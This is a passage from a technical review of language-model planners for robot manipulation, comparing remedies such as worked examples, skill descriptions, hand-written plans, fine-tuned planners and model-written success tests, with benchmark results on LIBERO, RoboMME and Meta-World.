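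Its own model, ERVLA, learns from reasoning text in some training examples but not others, and writes none at run time. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus was 86.9%, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. The content of the text also mattered. In a simpler model with a baseline success rate of 19.0% on VLABench, adding descriptions of the next movement raised the rate by 4.1 points, while adding the overall goal lowered it by 1.2.

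Dropping the text has a drawback that these success rates don't measure. Zentner and Ichter valued plans partly because a person can read and correct them before the robot moves, but a correction has no effect if the policy doesn't use the text. Wu, Li and colleagues instead checked sampled movements against the written step. This enforces the plan without retraining the policy, but it also enforces any steps that are wrong.

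Most of these tests also used tasks that the policy could nearly complete without help. In *LADDER*, however, policies that received the full instruction completed none of the tasks with five subgoals. On those tasks $v$ is zero, so following the plan helps even if most plans are bad.

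## Better prompts, hand-written plans and other remedies

A policy that follows its plans does better when more of the plans are good. In 2023, Zentner and Ichter expected better prompts to improve the low-quality plans in Language-World. They also suggested that people could write more plans by hand, either for the robot to use directly or to fine-tune the language model. They tested none of these ideas, but other researchers have since tested versions of all of them, mostly on other benchmarks and with much stronger models.

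Each remedy can prevent only some kinds of failure:

| Remedy | Failures it can prevent |
|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | replies in the wrong format, missing steps |
| A list of allowed skills and objects | steps that name something the robot lacks |
| Accurate notes on what each skill does | valid steps that don't do what the planner expects |
| Hand-written plans | all planning errors, but only for tasks known in advance |
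| A fine-tuned planner | wrong steps, commands the policy never learned |
| Success tests written by the model | failed attempts in the policy's training data |

### Worked examples

Zentner and Ichter took the worked examples in their prompts from only ten hand-written plans, so some tasks had no close match. More hand-written plans would have filled these gaps, but the study didn't test different numbers of examples or other ways of choosing them.

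Current models seem to gain little from extra worked examples in the prompt. In *M³P-R1* (2026), language models write code that a solver turns into robot motion. Going from one example to two or four gave only marginal or inconsistent improvements, even with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the examples came from the simpler type of problem, while the tests also included a harder type, so better-matched examples might have helped more.

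In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra one recorded demonstration of the same task in a different layout, either as images with arm positions or as text. Over 340 layouts of 34 simulated tasks, the model succeeded less often with a demonstration than without one. The model chose the arm's movements itself, so positions from another layout may have misled it in a way that a written plan would not. Neither study compared methods of choosing examples, so it is still unclear whether matching tasks by the spelling of their descriptions was a good method.

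General guidance can help much more. In *World Action Agent* (2026), a vision-language model controls a simulated arm and can consult reusable how-to notes. The tests used six groups of tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects and changed tasks. Success averaged 28.9% without notes, 43.3% with basic text notes, and 75.6% with notes that the system had developed further. The percentages suggest only about 15 attempts per group, but the overall gains are too large to be chance. The notes can also take little human work. With a note produced from one demonstration of turning on a stove, the system completed that task in all ten attempts.

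### What the planner knows about its skills

Restricting a plan to allowed actions prevents invented ones, but most tasks can still fail. In *STEP Planner*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model split a task into smaller and smaller subgoals until each matched one of the robot's actions. The model also checked that the robot could perform the action at that point. For example, a one-armed robot holding a cup can't pick up a plate. The system still succeeded on at most 34% of tasks in a household simulator and 25% on a real robot.

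Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, gave their planner a fixed menu of more than 35 skills. In simulation, their software skips any step whose type isn't on the menu, which keeps the program running but leaves the plan without that step. A menu also takes work to build. In this case, Claude Code wrote the skills and the researchers reviewed them.

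A false description of a skill can hurt performance more than a missing example. The RoboMME prompt's incorrect statement that the gripper reopens after pressing a button affected one task, in which the robot picks up highlighted objects. When Jedlicki and colleagues corrected the statement, GPT-6 Astra went from succeeding in 14 of 50 episodes to succeeding in all 50. GPT-4o improved only from 20 to 24, so a correct description helps only if the model can use it.

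In another run, GPT-6 Astra failed all 50 episodes of a task that depended on left and right, because the camera faced the robot and showed the two sides reversed. After Jedlicki and colleagues added a sentence explaining whose left was meant, the model completed all 50. Each correction was short, but the researchers had to run the tests and study the failures to know what to write.

Longer notes can make less difference. In *LogLook*, Jiang, Tong and Bing (2026) wrote a note for each type of RoboMME task, explaining the instruction and when the benchmark counts a step as done. GPT-6 Astra then chose target positions for the arm, and a motion planner moved it there. The last column leaves out failures where the motion planner found no path.

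| Notes given to the model | Success over 256 episodes | Failures with other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Full notes | 92.6% | 4 |
| Notes without the success criteria | 92.2% | 11 |
| No notes | 89.1% | 15 |

The success rates are close partly because the motion planner ended 9 to 15 episodes in each run, apparently at random. The other failures show the effect of the notes more clearly. On one task, the model without the success criteria carried a cube over its targets at a height of 14–16 cm, but the benchmark counts a pass only below about 12 cm. Jiang and colleagues took such thresholds from the benchmark's scoring code and measured matching heights on training episodes. Much of this work therefore taught the planner the benchmark's rules, and no such scoring code would exist for a robot in a home.

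### Writing plans by hand

Writing a plan by hand for each task takes little work when the set of tasks is fixed. The two plans that Zentner and Ichter printed in full have four and five condition–skill pairs. At half an hour per plan, one person could write the plans missing for 40 Language-World tasks in about 20 hours. That effort would soon be worthwhile for a factory robot that repeats a few tasks thousands of times.

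A plan can be reused more widely if it names objects instead of fixed positions. In one test, Grant and colleagues kept the plan unchanged and moved objects by 10 cm partway through the task. Their system located the objects again, retried failed steps, and completed 60.0% of trials.

Writing plans by hand defeats the purpose of a planner when people can ask for new tasks at any time. Suppose a kitchen has ten objects and five places to put them. Only 50 tasks move a single object, so a person could write a plan for each. But there are 787,500 ways to choose five objects and where to put each one. People could write the 50 short plans and have a language model combine them, but the model could make mistakes in doing so.

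A language model can also take over preparing one program per task. Grant and colleagues describe ASPIRE, which practises each task before its test and then runs one program per task. With Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded 98.9% of the time on six LIBERO-PRO settings. Each task cost $10.80 and took 46 minutes of computing. Grant and colleagues' own system, which used a much smaller model and did not practise, scored 74.4% on six settings and took a median of 18 seconds per episode. Like hand-written plans, ASPIRE requires someone to know the task in advance.

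Few studies directly compare hand-written and generated plans using the same learned policy. The closest substitute for hand-written plans is a benchmark's scripts, which can supply correct subgoals from the simulator's data. Jiang and colleagues tested the same π0.5 policy on 800 RoboMME episodes, using subgoals from either the simulator or GPT-6 Astra. The policy succeeded 82.2% of the time with the simulator's subgoals and 81.9% with GPT-6 Astra's.

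Results on individual tasks were less even. The table also includes a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL planner. The figures for this planner and the simulator come from RoboMME's published results, which is why the simulator's average is slightly higher here.

| Task | Simulator's subgoals | GPT-6 Astra's subgoals | Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL's subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube a set number of times | 100% | 98% | 93% |
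| Swinging a cube between targets a set number of times | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Repeating a demonstrated pattern | 97% | 86% | 7% |
| Stopping a moving cube at the right moment | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 84.1% | 81.9% | 32.7% |

On average, a person writing subgoals for this policy could hardly have improved on GPT-6 Astra, although the model had hand-written notes and depth data. Weaker planners leave more room for improvement. In *PAIR*, where Qwen3-VL-8B was the planner, correct subtasks added about 15 points of progress. A fixed list written by a person might also do worse than the simulator's subgoals, because the simulator can track what the robot has already done.

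### Fine-tuning the planner

Fine-tuning might extend the benefits of hand-written plans to tasks that lack them. *TouchWorld* trained a small Qwen3-VL model to name the next subtask for a two-handed robot and compared it with models that lacked this training. It measured how often the subtask was correct and how often the robot carried it out. The last column shows how well each planner recognized when the task moved from one phase to the next.

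| Planner | Correct subtask | Successful execution | Phase changes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untuned | 43% | 34% | 62% |
| 32 billion parameters, untuned | 69% | 54% | 71% |
| 4 billion parameters, tuned | 73% | 60% | 76% |
| 4 billion parameters, tuned, with memory | 88% | 65% | 82% |

The tuned 4B planner with memory clearly beat an untuned planner eight times its size. But memory raised the share of correct subtasks by 15 percentage points and the rate of successful execution by only 5. Assuming the robot succeeded only when the subtask was correct, it carried out 82% of the correct subtasks without memory and 74% with it. Some of the newly correct subtasks may have been harder for the policy.

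The training took a lot of human work. People steered the robot through 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks and divided the recordings into labelled subtasks, which produced 128,866 training examples. The planner's tests apparently used the same six tasks, so its advantage may come partly from knowing the labels that the policy expects. Knowing those labels is useful on the six tasks, but the tests don't show that the planner would do well on new ones.

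Other results on fine-tuning are mixed. The Qwen3-VL planner in the previous table was also fine-tuned but did far worse than GPT-6 Astra with the same kind of policy. One possible reason, judging by the training format in *RoboMME* (2026), is that the planner receives a list of its own earlier subgoals at each step, so an early mistake can stay in its input. In *World Action Agent*, by contrast, fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model raised success from 0% to 55.0% on tasks like those in its training and from 1.7% to 43.3% on other tasks.

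A planner can also learn from the results of its plans, as in Meta Plan Optimization (*MPO*, Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025). A meta plan is a short general plan, such as finding a CD, taking it to a desk lamp and using the lamp to look at it.

1. GPT-4o summarizes successful recordings as general plans, and people correct them.
2. An 8-billion-parameter planner trains on these plans.
3. The planner writes five new plans for each training task, and a separate language-model agent attempts the task five times with each plan.
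4. Further training makes the planner more likely to write the plan with the highest average score and less likely to write the one with the lowest.

If attempt $i$ with plan $p$ earns a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the plan's score is

$$Q(p) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i$$

With these plans, the average reward of an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 35.3 to 53.6 out of 100, and GPT-4o's rose from 69.6 to 79.4. When the planner had trained only on the corrected summaries, its plans slightly lowered the scores of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on both benchmarks. After the full training, which included learning from results, its plans raised both scores.

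These tests took place in text environments, where the agent types a command and receives a written description of the result. The agent can't drop an object by gripping it badly, and attempts are quick. One of the benchmarks, ALFWorld, has 3,321 training tasks, so 25 attempts at each would total about 83,000. At a minute per attempt, a single robot would need about 58 days without a break.

A robot's physical failures would also make the scores less reliable. Suppose all five plans for a task are equally good, and the robot succeeds half the time with each. After five attempts per plan, at least one plan would outscore another by chance 99% of the time, and the planner would train on a difference in quality that didn't exist. More attempts per plan would reduce the problem, and they would be easier to run in simulation.

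### Tests written by the model

An automatic test can also label each attempt as a success or failure, so people don't have to. Ha, Florence and Song (2023), in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, had a language model write both a plan and a test for each task. For "raise the mailbox flag", the test would check the angle of the flag's hinge in the simulator. If an attempt failed the test, the robot repeated the same plan with different random choices of grasp and path. Only attempts that passed became training data for a new policy.

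| Version | Average success over five groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| Generated plans, no retries | 8.8% |
| Generated plans with tests and retries | 33.8% |
| Policy trained on successes without retries | 32.2% |
| Policy trained on successes with retries | 67.0% |

The trained policy did better than the system that collected its training data, because it learned from successes and from recoveries after failed grasps. It received only the task description, so it needed no plan when it ran.

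The tests mostly seem to have caught poor movements. On the mailbox task, every plan and test was correct, but success rates for the four subtasks ranged from 28.5% to 94.2%. Repeating a plan with a missing step would not have added the step, but the filter could still have kept the failed attempts out of the training data.

A filter works well only if its tests are correct. GPT-3 wrote correct tests 91.1% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both models are very old, and current ones would surely do better. The tests read contacts and positions from the simulator, so Ha and colleagues collected training data only in simulation. A policy trained this way later moved unfamiliar objects on a real robot with 76% success.

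*SkillComposer* (2026) uses a similar loop to improve programs. Adding a second language model to evaluate the first model's programs raised success from 14% to 94% on requests such as "put the fork up to the user's mouth", and from 2% to 98% on requests with several steps. It also increased the time taken from about 16 seconds to about 50.

### Problems that a better plan leaves in place

A prompt can't give a robot a skill it doesn't have. In *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026) let the planner request a new skill. In a Meta-World example, they withheld the skill for opening a drawer. The language model tried the skills for opening a door and for reaching, and when both failed, the system trained a drawer skill and added it to the library. Training each Meta-World skill used 50 successful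 scripted demonstrations as well as trial and error, so someone already had to be able to script the task. On a real robot, each new skill needed 30 human demonstrations.

Better plans also don't help a policy that ignores them, and the policy's physical limits can hide improvements in planning. When Jiang and colleagues changed only the planner's memory and kept π0.5 as the policy, each version completed 104 of 128 episodes. Their results differed in 14 episodes, and the policy's own errors, such as empty grasps and late button presses, decided 12 of them.

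The clearest case is peg insertion, where π0.5 succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes with correct subgoals from the simulator. When GPT-6 Astra instead sent target positions to the motion planner, it succeeded in 46 of 50.
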